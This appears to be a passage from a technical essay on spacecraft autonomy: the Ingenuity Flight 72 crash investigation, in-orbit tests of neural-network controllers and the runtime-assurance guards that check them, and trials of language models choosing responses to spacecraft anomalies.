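Twelve days later, the team commanded a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. A similar hop had followed the emergency landing on Flight 53 without trouble. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the sequence:

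| Time after take-off | Event on Flight 72 |
|---|---|
| Before 19 seconds | Climbs to 12 metres, hovers and takes pictures |
| 19 seconds | Starts to descend |
| About 20 seconds | Navigation software cannot find enough features |
| By 32 seconds | On the ground, with communication lost |

Ingenuity lost track of ground features a second after it began to descend, so it was already doing what its emergency rule would have required. But to land safely it needed an accurate measurement of its sideways speed, which the software could no longer provide.

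### How a small error becomes a sideways landing

Suppose the software's estimate has the helicopter level when it is really tilted by a small angle $\theta$. The rotors then push it sideways. The accelerometers do not reveal this, because they measure the push along the rotor axis, which the software takes to be vertical. Without pictures to correct the estimate, the calculated sideways speed stays at zero while the true speed grows. With Martian gravity $g$ at 3.71 metres per second squared, the speed after a time $t$ is

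$$v = g\,t\tan\theta$$

*Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) reports that in tests on Earth, the orientation estimate drifted by about 1.5 degrees after two minutes of flight. An error of that size would produce a sideways speed of 1.2 metres per second after 12 seconds.

| Tilt error | Sideways acceleration | Speed after 5 seconds | Speed after 12 seconds |
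|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.03 m/s² | 0.16 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| 1° | 0.06 m/s² | 0.32 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| 1.5° | 0.10 m/s² | 0.49 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| 3.2° | 0.21 m/s² | 1.04 m/s | 2.49 m/s |

The landing gear could withstand a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, and a constant tilt error of about two thirds of a degree would exceed that limit in 12 seconds. An error of 3.2 degrees would produce the speed of Flight 71's hard landing in the same time. These figures are only illustrations, because JPL describes the sideways speed on Flight 72 only as high.

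The flight height also mattered. Ingenuity was designed to fly at 5 metres and descend at 1 metre per second. A descent from that height without the camera would have taken five seconds, and a tilt error of 1.5 degrees would have left the helicopter just inside its limit. On Flight 72, however, it descended from 12 metres. Ignoring the camera near the ground was harmless on ordinary flights because the last metre took about a second, so the same tilt error added only 0.1 metres per second.

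### The investigation

JPL investigated the crash with AeroVironment, which had helped design the helicopter and supplied major parts. They presented their conclusions in December 2024, and JPL said a full NASA technical report would follow within weeks.

In the scenario investigators consider most likely, navigation errors left Ingenuity moving sideways at high speed as it landed on the slope of a sand ripple. The impact made it pitch and roll abruptly, which bent the spinning blades beyond their limits. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotors then vibrated so strongly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the resulting demand for power cut off communication.

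Some parts of this chain have better evidence than others. Flight data recorded the shortage of features directly. Pictures taken afterwards showed that the helicopter had bounced and thrown sand away from its legs, as on Flight 71, which suggests a fast sideways landing. The four matching breaks suggest that all the blades were under similar loads, and a structural analysis found that they broke at a weak point. These findings are evidence against the team's first theory, reported by Scientific American in January 2024, that the rotor had hit the ground.

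The order of events around touchdown is less certain. Grip said at the December briefing that wear similar to metal fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, might have broken the blades just before landing. He also said that steep slopes may have contributed to the navigation errors, so bland ground may not have been the only cause.

The helicopter's shadow is another possible factor. In The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, the leader of AeroVironment's Ingenuity team suggests that the helicopter may have begun to chase its shadow as it descended. Delaune's description of the software makes this plausible. The software's outlier test normally removed points on the shadow because they moved differently from the many points on the ground. If few ground points remained, many of the points still being tracked could have been on the shadow. A shadow moves with the helicopter,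 so tracking it would make a drifting helicopter appear to be still. JPL's summary of the investigation does not mention this possibility.

The investigators recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features, and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong. Ingenuity's navigation also assumed flat ground, and work on later helicopters had already begun to remove that assumption. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) presents a method for cliffs, craters and steep slopes. It still needs visible features to track, however, so it would not by itself solve the problem of smooth sand. *MARTIAN* (2026) uses pictures from orbit to generate artificial aerial views of Mars for training learned navigation systems.

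### Why 70 flights were weak evidence

Engineers designed Ingenuity's navigation software by hand rather than training it on data. They chose how it detected points, matched them and rejected outliers, and they could state many of its limits before launch. But when Grip and colleagues named its two main disadvantages, they listed difficulty with rough terrain and slow drift in position and heading, and did not include ground with little visual texture. They also reported 247 simulated flights that varied the terrain, including its texture, and every landing stayed well within the landing limits.

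Outdoor tests had shown that the navigation got worse gradually outside the normal range of conditions, mainly by becoming less accurate about position. The early flights on Mars fitted this pattern. In Delaune's figures for the first 13 flights, position errors reached 6 per cent of the distance flown, with the worst on Flight 9, while speed estimates remained accurate. Position errors meant landing in the wrong place, and a larger landing area could allow for that, but not for the software losing its measurement of speed, as it did over the sand ripples.

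The planners' precautions may have made flights over bland ground more likely. Brown wrote in 2023 that the team generally looked for the smoothest and flattest terrain, partly because the laser altimeter was sensitive to large changes in height. Smooth ground suited the flat-ground assumption but tended to have less texture.

The number of successful flights was also weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, as with Remote Agent's 3,000 runs on Earth without a deadlock. Even if every flight had carried a 4.2 per cent risk of a crash, or about one in 24, Ingenuity would have had a 5 per cent chance of surviving the first 70. Conditions changed, too, and the most relevant evidence for wide stretches of featureless sand came from Flight 70, on which the navigation struggled, and Flight 71, which ended in a hard landing.

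Unlike the teams behind Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R, Ingenuity's operators had warning of the change, from pictures of the ground and data from each flight. But less than four weeks passed between Flight 70 and the crash, and after Flight 71 they had few good options because the helicopter was sitting among the ripples and could leave only by flying. With hindsight, a hop to 5 metres would have been safer than one to 12, but it would have shown less of the surroundings, and the purpose of the hop was to find out where the helicopter had landed.

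### The case for flying on

After roughly 60 flights, the head of AeroVironment's team asked colleagues whether to retire Ingenuity while it still worked. The overwhelming majority wanted to keep testing what the helicopter could do, even if that meant it would eventually fail in flight. NASA had sent it as a technology demonstration, and the team would have learned little more about flying on Mars by leaving it parked.

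Ingenuity flew about 17.7 kilometres, more than 30 times as far as planned, and spent over two hours in the air. It scouted routes for Perseverance and photographed places the rover could not reach. If each further flight had carried a one-in-20 risk of ending the mission, continuing instead of retiring the helicopter would have added 20 flights on average, counting the last one.

The crash also had limited consequences. It did not harm Perseverance or interrupt the rover's work, and Ingenuity's computers, battery and sensors survived. In December 2024 the helicopter was still collecting weather data, although the team expected to lose contact with it within a month as the rover drove out of range.

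## Neural networks in orbit: losses outside the training data and the guards against them

Engineers find most of a neural network's limits by testing, unlike the limits of Ingenuity's hand-written navigation software. They have extensively tested networks that estimate a satellite's position and orientation from a picture. Since 2024, several teams have also used networks to help steer real spacecraft, in short tests with narrow tasks.

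### Pictures from a computer, a laboratory and space

A spacecraft that has to repair or dock with a satellite needs the satellite's pose, its position and orientation relative to the camera. In one common method, a neural network locates known points on the satellite in the camera image, such as the corners of a solar panel, and a geometric calculation then finds the pose that best fits those locations. If a docking fitting is 1 metre from the satellite's centre, an orientation error of 1 degree misplaces it by about 2 centimetres, and an error of 10 degrees by about 17 centimetres.

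Training takes tens of thousands of pictures with known poses. Few such pictures exist from orbit, so researchers generate them by computer. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) describes the first public dataset for this task, SPEED, released in February 2019. ESA and Stanford University based a later competition on its successor, SPEED+. According to *How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap* (2024), the competition was meant to measure how well the best methods worked and to close the gap between computer-generated and real pictures.

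All the pictures show Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, or a mock-up of it. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) adds a small set of pictures taken in space:

| Pictures | Number | Lighting | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 59,960 | Computer-generated | 80% for training, 20% for validation |
| Lightbox | 6,740 | Diffuse light in a laboratory | Testing |
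| Sunlamp | 2,791 | Direct light in a laboratory | Testing |
| PRISMA flight | 25 | Real conditions in orbit | Testing |

The laboratory pictures differ from the synthetic ones mainly in lighting and in the texture of the satellite's surface. *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) calls the sunlamp set the hardest, because direct light overexposes the pictures. The network cannot find any points where the surface appears plain white.

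One way researchers have tried to narrow the gap is data augmentation, in which they alter the synthetic pictures, for example by adding blur or noise, so that the network relies less on details found only in those pictures. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) adds a second stage, in which the network keeps adjusting to pictures of the real target as they arrive. This matches a real mission, where such pictures become available only when the spacecraft reaches the target.

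*Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025) also uses laboratory pictures with known poses. In its examples from the lightbox set, the adapted network placed the satellite's known points closer to their true positions than a network with ordinary extra training did, but a few examples don't show how often it would be wrong in flight. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) deals with targets that have no computer model. It uses a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's three-dimensional appearance from pictures and can then generate new views of it. The tests include 2,371 laboratory pictures that imitate a slow approach to a tumbling satellite.

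Labelled laboratory pictures prepare a network for the lighting that the laboratory imitated. Adjusting the network during the approach could also help with lighting that nobody expected, but the spacecraft doesn't know the true pose, so it can't directly measure whether the adjustment improved the estimate.

Success in the laboratory is also only indirect evidence of how a network will perform in space, and 25 flight pictures add little. A network that failed on one flight picture in ten would still have a 7 per cent chance of getting all 25 right, even if the pictures were independent. They probably are not independent, because they all come from one mission and show one satellite. A satellite that had lost a solar panel in a collision would look unlike anything in the four sets.

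In November 2026 researchers were still working on the gap. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) concerns conformal prediction, a method for attaching an error range to each estimate. Suppose engineers test a finished network on 99 pictures with known poses and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If a new picture comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so

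$$P(\text{new error} \le \text{95th smallest error}) \ge \frac{95}{100}$$

This holds however the network works internally, but only if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99. If those were synthetic, the guarantee does not cover a real picture taken in harsh sunlight, so adapting the method to spacecraft requires handling this change of source.

### CAPSTONE and Astrobee: networks with a solver or a check behind them

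A wrong pose estimate is harmless until a spacecraft acts on it. In two of the first tests of neural networks that help steer spacecraft, the network's output passed through other software before reaching the engines.

CAPSTONE is a small satellite that has orbited the Moon since 2022. Advanced Space (2024), the company that operates it, sent it a program called NNEP, in which a neural network designs the engine burns that keep the satellite in its orbit. The first run failed because of an incorrect file path, an error the software handled safely. As on Remote Agent's flight, the one unexpected problem came from ordinary software around the new method. In the second run, the network designed a manoeuvre and a separate program, Safety Check, approved it. The company's announcement doesn't mention an engine burn.

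CAPSTONE had also run SigmaZero, a network that classifies navigation anomalies. Advanced Space gave the network simulated data in which the satellite had made a small manoeuvre that the navigation software had not accounted for. The output exactly matched the solution computed on Earth, so the network ran correctly on the flight computer, but the engineers had chosen the anomaly.

Popplewell, Ré and Hanf (2025), in *Autonomous Onboard Maneuver*, evaluate NNEP for two other lunar missions. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes the baseline onboard guidance for CAPSTONE's successor, CAPSTONE 02, which uses convex optimisation instead. This method finds the best manoeuvre within stated limits and allows for errors in navigation and in the burns.

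The test on Astrobee is more informative because it included conditions outside the network's training distribution. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 centimetres wide, that flies inside the International Space Station by blowing air. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) reports a four-hour session on 13 February 2025. The robot's planner normally starts from a straight line and improves it step by step until the path avoids obstacles and stays within the robot's limits. In the experiment, a network trained on about 13,000 solved problems supplied the starting path instead, which the planner then improved with the same solver.

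Astrobee flew 18 trajectories. The team ran each planning problem both ways and compared the average number of solver steps:

| Task | Starting from a straight line | Starting from the network's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without turning | 2,096 | 2,357 |
| Moves with rotation | 634 | 254 |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 |

The network halved the solver's work for familiar obstacles but slightly increased it for unfamiliar ones. In most of the unfamiliar cases, the network's draft path broke the planner's constraints, for example by going straight through the obstacle, and the solver had to repair it. The solver enforced the safety limits regardless of the draft, so bad drafts only added computing time, about 1.5 seconds on average.

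In Banerjee and colleagues' averages for unfamiliar obstacles, the paths that began with the network's draft scored about 12 per cent worse on the planner's measure of control effort, although they write that the final path was the same from either start. A solver that repairs a bad draft can therefore produce a safe path without producing the best one.

Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* describes further protections for the experiment: the obstacles were virtual, a second robot was available and operators could abort a run. Astrobee's position estimate sometimes drifted in parts of the module with few visual features, much as Ingenuity's navigation had trouble over smooth sand. The team therefore chose areas with more features and turned the robot less, so the session did not test how the planner performs when the position estimate is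 badly wrong.

### InnoCube and the AFRL satellite: networks that turn a spacecraft

The next two networks controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit. Their developers trained both by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. An earlier European attempt to do this on the OPS-SAT satellite never reached full neural control in orbit.

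*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Würzburg's tests of a neural network on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. Once a second, the network received the satellite's estimated orientation, rotation and wheel speeds and commanded the torque of its three reaction wheels. In the first test, on 30 October 2025, it brought the satellite to within 1 degree of the target orientation in 114 seconds and kept it there for more than four and a half minutes, until the test ended. Later runs lasted up to 15 minutes and included as many as seven turns.

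A parallel program called the Safety Cage monitored the satellite but never had to act. If the satellite had rotated faster than 20 degrees per second, for example, the program would have switched off the network and stopped sending commands to the wheels and magnets. InnoCube could then have tumbled safely because it has solar panels on all its long sides.

The wheels had faults that the simulator had not included. A wheel sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. At low speeds, a wheel could stop responding and then suddenly jump. One speed reading was wrong by about 185 revolutions per minute. The team left these faults out of the network's training to test how well it would handle them. The network still reached the target within 1 degree, but in one series of seven turns it took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation.

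This is the best evidence among the four tests that a network can tolerate conditions missing from its training. It may have helped that training varied other conditions, including how hard the satellite was to turn, and added noise and bias to the sensor readings. The faults were also mild. A network can handle a wheel that is slow to respond without a new strategy, by sending further commands until the wheel responds. InnoCube's ordinary controller got within 1 degree in only three of the same seven turns, but Djebko and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the controller's designers never aimed for that accuracy.

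The accuracy figures are also limited because they come from the satellite's own gyroscopes, the same ones that supplied the network with the satellite's orientation. If the gyroscopes drifted, the network would turn the satellite to the wrong orientation, but the data would still show a small error.

In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that, in a similar test, a network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit and without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what appears to be the same flight. In this account, the network chose a series of orientations, and the attitude-control system turned the satellite. The satellite had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees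 of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

After about 1,250 seconds, the satellite turned more than 30 degrees away from the target to stay clear of the Sun. Pointing at the target conflicts with avoiding the Sun whenever the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the target direction, so missing the target was not necessarily a mistake. The behaviour closely matched simulations the team later ran from the satellite's actual starting conditions.

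Before the flight, the team had run thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight more that also included the attitude-control hardware. In the processor tests, they found that the software calculated the orientations incorrectly and that the commands came too quickly for the satellite to settle between them. Either problem could have spoiled the flight even if the network had been perfectly trained.

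| Test | What the network did | Duration | Protection | Unforeseen events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPSTONE | Designed a manoeuvre | Two runs | Separate check of the design | Wrong file path |
| Astrobee | Drafted flight paths | Four-hour session | Solver, operators and spare robot | None reported; unfamiliar obstacles were part of the test |
| InnoCube | Commanded wheel torques | Up to 15 minutes at a time | Safety Cage | Wheel delays and false speed readings |
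| AFRL satellite | Chose orientations | Within one orbit | Extensive testing beforehand; guards only recorded their decisions | None reported |

### Novelty detectors and false alarms

The AFRL flight carried two kinds of guard in shadow mode, recording their decisions without carrying them out. One was a watchdog that monitored the network. Hobbs and colleagues had run the network in simulation and fitted a statistical model relating its internal values to its performance. In flight, the watchdog's forecast of the network's performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement.

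The watchdog also worked as a novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike its training data. A simple detector might record the average and usual spread of a measurement in that data and raise an alarm when a new value lies far outside that spread. The watchdog's novelty score stayed low throughout the flight because the situation resembled the simulations. The flight therefore tested its forecasts under familiar conditions but didn't test whether it could detect novelty.

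Rare events make such alarms hard to use. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves something novel, and the detector catches 95 per cent of novel cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In 10,000 decisions it produces on average 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones, or 105 false alarms for each true one. The probability that an alarm is true is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

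A controller that makes one decision a second, like InnoCube's, makes 10,000 in under three hours. With this detector, it would get a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, as a persistence filter does in ordinary fault protection. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row starting at any given moment would be one in a million. A novel event that lasted long enough would still trigger three in a row 86 per cent of the time, with the third alarm coming two seconds after the first. But false alarms are often not independent. An unusual but harmless angle of sunlight can last for minutes and trigger an alarm every second.

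The harm done by false alarms depends on how the spacecraft responds to them. Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding a detector to Astrobee so that the planner can return to its usual straight-line start when the network is unreliable. A false alarm would then add about 7 seconds of computing for a familiar obstacle, a delay the robot could tolerate 100 times for each true alarm. A spacecraft that entered safe mode at every alarm would get little work done. With the numbers above, responding to an alarm makes sense only if ignoring a true one would do at least 105 times as much damage as responding to a false one.

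The 95 per cent detection rate is also harder to establish than the 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Engineers can measure false alarms on ordinary flight data, but to measure detection they need examples of novel events, which they have to invent or take from another dataset. An unforeseen failure may resemble none of these examples, and it may not even look unusual. Hakuto-R's speed and orientation, for example, were those of a normal landing as it approached its estimated zero height.

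### Runtime assurance

The other guard on the AFRL flight was runtime assurance, a simpler, checked program that monitors a complex controller and overrides it near a safety limit. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a verified backup takes over when a system approaches the edge of its safe range. The guard only has to calculate whether the spacecraft could still stay safe after a command, regardless of how the network chose it.

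Take a spacecraft approaching a space station with 100 metres of room to stop. If its thrusters can slow it by 0.05 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 0.05 \times 100} \approx 3.2 \text{ m/s}$$

The limit falls to 2 metres per second with 40 metres left, and to 1 metre per second with 10. At each step, the guard calculates the speed and distance that the network's next command would lead to. It allows the command if that speed is below the limit for that distance, and brakes otherwise. Waiting until the spacecraft is dangerously close would leave too little room to stop. If the thrusters take five seconds to respond, the limit at 100 metres falls to about 2.9 metres per second.

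The guard can intervene by handing control to a backup or by changing the network's command as little as necessary. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes AFRL's research programme as using a checker that either passes the command on or modifies it. Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish a backup that only prevents an accident, such as a switch to safe mode, from one that can finish the task by simpler means. A lander needs the second kind because it cannot stop in mid-descent.

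*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) tests a guard on a simulated satellite that switches between modes of operation. In 1,000 simulations without the guard, the satellite always failed before completing ten orbits, usually because it ran out of power. It survived every simulation with the guard. This comparison somewhat overstates the guard's value, because a controller that always fails is easy to improve on. In 20.4 per cent of the states in the guard's model, no action could guarantee safety. The guard therefore has to keep the satellite out of those states, and it may not be able to save the satellite if a sudden failure puts it into one.

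The evidence from flight is thinner. InnoCube's Safety Cage could intervene but never needed to. AFRL's guards ran during the flight without being able to intervene, and Hobbs and colleagues leave the runtime assurance results to a later paper. None of the four tests shows a guard saving a spacecraft from a bad neural command in orbit, although Astrobee's solver did correct bad drafts before the robot moved.

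### A learned controller with a verified shield

A guard that can only stop a spacecraft or put it into safe mode is of little use if the spacecraft is damaged and needs active control to survive. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, proposes combining a learned controller that adapts to faults with a verified guard, called a shield. A small language model turns instructions into goals, a verifier screens them, and the controller steers the spacecraft. The shield enforces nine formal safety rules. Shojaei verified the part of the shield that predicts the spacecraft's motion with a model checker, the kind of program that found Remote Agent's deadlock.

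The controller's task is easiest to see with a reversed actuator, one that pushes the opposite way from its command. An ordinary controller corrects an error in orientation by turning the spacecraft against it. If its correction has the wrong sign, the error $x$ grows instead of shrinking:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx \quad \text{becomes} \quad \frac{dx}{dt} = +kx$$

With $k$ at 0.1 per second, an error of 1 degree grows to 2.7 degrees after 10 seconds and 20 degrees after 30. Pushing harder only makes it grow faster. The learned controller instead infers the fault in flight and adjusts its commands to match.

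In simulation, the learned controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4 per cent of faults in which an actuator pushed with the wrong strength. An ordinary controller that could not recognise faults recovered from none. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55 per cent of the wrong-strength faults.

All these faults were within the range the controller was trained on. Beyond that range, a retrained version still recovered from most faults, between 57 and 67 per cent. Quadrupling the training data from within the range made it worse. Shojaei concludes that the variety of faults in training matters more than the amount of data.

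The simulations also showed that the shield could interfere with the controller. Shojaei's first shield latched, which means it never released the spacecraft from a safe hold. A controller needs time to infer a fault, and meanwhile the spacecraft may drift towards a limit. The shield could then take over permanently just before the controller would have recovered.

Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a deadline, set by a form of conformal prediction, which can bound recovery times as it does errors in pose estimates. For example, if 95 of 99 earlier recoveries took less than 40 seconds, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that a comparable one will too, so the shield can wait 40 seconds before it steps in. Shojaei reports that the controller's autonomy was 94.5 per cent with this change, and the shield still caught the cases in which the controller failed to recover.

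As with pictures, this calculation assumes that the new fault comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An unforeseen fault may take longer to recover from, in which case the shield would end a recovery that was about to succeed. It may also be too urgent to wait 40 seconds, and the other safety rules would have to cover that case. So far, the whole design has worked only in simulation, with faults that Shojaei selected.

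### When the guard has the wrong facts

A proof that a guard works always rests on assumptions about the spacecraft. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists the assumptions behind one guard, which its developers tested on a ground platform: the model of how the spacecraft moves, limits on outside disturbances and on what the actuators can do, and a verified set of states from which the backup works. A failure can make any of these assumptions false.

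In the braking example, suppose the guard allows 3.16 metres per second, exactly the limit for 100 metres, and then brakes fully:

| What is wrong | Room available | Room needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 m | 100 m | No impact |
| The true distance is 20 m shorter than estimated | 80 m | 100 m | 1.4 m/s |
| The thrusters give half their expected braking | 100 m | 200 m | 2.2 m/s |

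In both failures, the guard calculates correctly from the information it has, but the result shows a safe approach until it is too late. The first failure comes from a wrong state estimate, and the second from a model of the healthy spacecraft that no longer fits the damaged one. A lower speed limit adds some margin. At 2 metres per second, the spacecraft would stop in time even if both errors occurred together, but with no margin left. A lower limit also slows every normal approach.

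A guard that uses the same state estimate as the controller is especially vulnerable, because one error in the estimate can make both fail. On Schiaparelli, a guard using the lander's estimated height would have calculated, like the landing software, that the lander was below the ground. A second copy of the same program does not protect against such an error. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power stations, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults that affect every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

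One way to follow this advice is to choose limits that depend as little as possible on estimates. InnoCube's Safety Cage limited the wheels' speed as well as the satellite's rotation. Based on Djebko and colleagues' figures, a wheel speeding up from rest to its limit can turn the satellite at most about 12 degrees per second around either of its two short axes, even if the satellite's orientation estimate is completely wrong. Around the long axis, a wheel can turn it at about 24 degrees per second, above the safe limit of 20, so the Safety Cage also needed a correct gyroscope reading for that axis.

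Another way is to give the guard a separate source of information. In 2026 NASA tested a navigation program on CAPSTONE that calculated the satellite's position from its own pictures of the Moon, Earth and other bodies. Contact fell to a few passes a week while the large antennas on Earth were supporting Artemis II, and at times the pictures gave better results than Earth-based methods. A guard could compare a position calculated this way with the controller's.

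Outdated models of the spacecraft's own parts need a different remedy. Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* describes s-FEAST, software that pinpoints a fault and returns control to the ordinary software once the danger is dealt with. It can also run a cycle of tests before a risky action to make sure everything works. Testing the thrusters before the approach could reveal the lost braking power and give the guard the right limit, but ten seconds of testing during the approach, at 3.2 metres per second, would use up 32 of the 100 metres.

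## Language models asked to diagnose failures and choose a response

A guard can block a dangerous command, but it can't work out what has broken or what the spacecraft should do next. Several teams have tested whether a language model could. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and it can answer questions in plain language. The text includes textbooks, manuals and program code, so the model learns engineering knowledge that nobody chose for a particular spacecraft.

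The main argument for using a language model when no preset rule covers a failure is its broad knowledge. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) argues that preset thresholds work for known failures but can't anticipate unknown faults or slow deterioration. Livingstone, the diagnosis program on Deep Space 1, could label a fault "unknown" but couldn't then propose a repair. A language model isn't limited to a fixed list of causes. On Mars Global Surveyor, for example, it could in principle have used the everyday fact that sunlight heats things to suggest turning the hot battery away from the Sun.

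That explanation is easy to find afterwards, with the relevant facts side by side, but on board those facts are spread over many streams of numbers. *PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026) cites a benchmark in which general language models did reasonably well on single spacecraft signals but broke down on many signals at once. Letting the models look things up in a database did not help. In the ESA mission data the paper analysed, a typical anomaly or rare event affected about 18 channels.

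### Getting a model on board

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Even if engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, a model with 70 billion of them needs

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 35 \text{ gigabytes}$$

of memory. Islam and Moraliyage propose a repair system for CubeSats, satellites about the size of a shoebox, and plan to run it on a computer with 8 to 16 gigabytes. They chose models with 1.1 or 1.3 billion parameters, which take up less than 1 gigabyte and would draw an estimated 2 to 5 watts. They have not yet measured how well such a model finds or repairs faults.

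Small models already run in space. ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* describes how the YAM-9 satellite used Google's Gemma 3, a model small enough for a laptop, to identify features in its own pictures. In tests on the ground, the system classified 88.2 per cent of 7,960 images correctly, but it had processed only two live pictures in orbit.

The consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton announced in August 2024 that it had run a language model on a computer aboard the International Space Station. According to Via Satellite (2024), the team repeated the experiment four times with new questions and got repeatable responses. The team used the model to find information in instruction manuals and operating documents, according to Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space*. The model used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software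 searches a set of documents and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from.

Language models can state invented facts as fluently as true ones, and retrieval is a common defence against this. In Booz Allen's *Large Language Models in Space—and Beyond*, the project's leader says that a 22-kilobyte update eliminated false responses, but the company gives no figures to support the claim. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 consecutive correct answers.

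A later version, Space Llama, used a model from Meta. It was meant to replace paper documents and make astronauts less dependent on instructions from the ground, according to Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025). Reim, in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station*, reports that the system was found "fully functional" in a test on 24 April 2025. Looking up a procedure can help an astronaut who already knows what has failed, but neither station test asked the model to diagnose a fault.

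Boeing (2026) came closer to fault handling in January, when it announced a prototype that runs a small open model on space-grade hardware and turns data into plain-language summaries and alerts for operators. The announcement is less clear about what a future version would do in an emergency. It describes "safe, preset steps", which fault protection already provides, but also quotes a vice president who says the AI could be trained to respond without being pre-programmed. Boeing gives no accuracy figures for either.

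### Ten scenarios and three models

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three models whose parameters anyone can download chose responses to ten made-up anomalies. The anomalies came from student mission designs, including navigation satellites for Mars, buoys on Saturn's moon Titan and a team of underwater minesweepers.

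Each prompt contained the round-trip light time, the time until the event would become critical, a quantitative description of the anomaly, and a fixed list of possible responses. The model had to choose one, explain why, and state its confidence. Each model answered each scenario three times at each of two settings that controlled how much its answers could vary, for a total of 180 calls. The accuracies below use the majority answer at the setting with less variation. The last column shows the range of true accuracies that would be statistically compatible with each score if the ten scenarios were a random sample.

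| Model or rule | Correct out of 10 | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 | 80% | 49–94% |
| Qwen3-A22B | 6 | 60% | 31–83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 50% | 24–76% |
| Always the most cautious option | 0 | 0% | |

The ranges are wide because the 180 calls covered only ten different questions. Repeating a question shows whether a model gives the same answer each time, but not how well it would answer a new one.

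One of the missed questions concerned clock drift in a swarm of 100 tiny satellites near Jupiter. The satellites share a radio channel by transmitting in turn in 18-millisecond slots, so their clocks have to agree closely. Llama and Qwen3 both chose to correct the clock immediately. According to the study's answer key, the swarm should have tolerated the drift, because the correction would take 8 minutes and the lost observing time would outweigh the benefit. de Curtò and colleagues write that this trade-off requires operational knowledge the models don't have, and suggest supplying it through tables of mission data. If the prompt did not include how much observing time a correction would take up, a human engineer could not have worked out the answer from it either.

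DeepSeek made a different kind of mistake with a Titan buoy whose generator supplied 10 per cent less power than the buoy needed. The model consistently chose to continue full scientific work, even though it takes no specialised knowledge to see that this would eventually drain the battery. The most cautious option was also wrong, so the correct response was presumably in between, such as switching off part of the load.

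The models were almost as confident when they were wrong (0.82 on average) as when they were right (0.84), so a spacecraft could not reliably use their confidence to decide when to wait for Earth or fall back on safe mode. In the clock scenario, Llama and Qwen3 gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.92, so even a rule that accepted only answers above 0.9 would have accepted it.

De Curtò and colleagues recommend a majority vote instead. In the clock scenario, a vote among the three models would have chosen the wrong answer by two to one. Voting among repeated answers from a single model would rarely change the outcome, because at the less variable setting 98.9 per cent of the answers agreed with the majority.

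The test was also easier than a real unforeseen failure because someone had already thought of the correct response and put it on the list. In a real case the model would have to come up with the response itself, and many possible commands would do damage.

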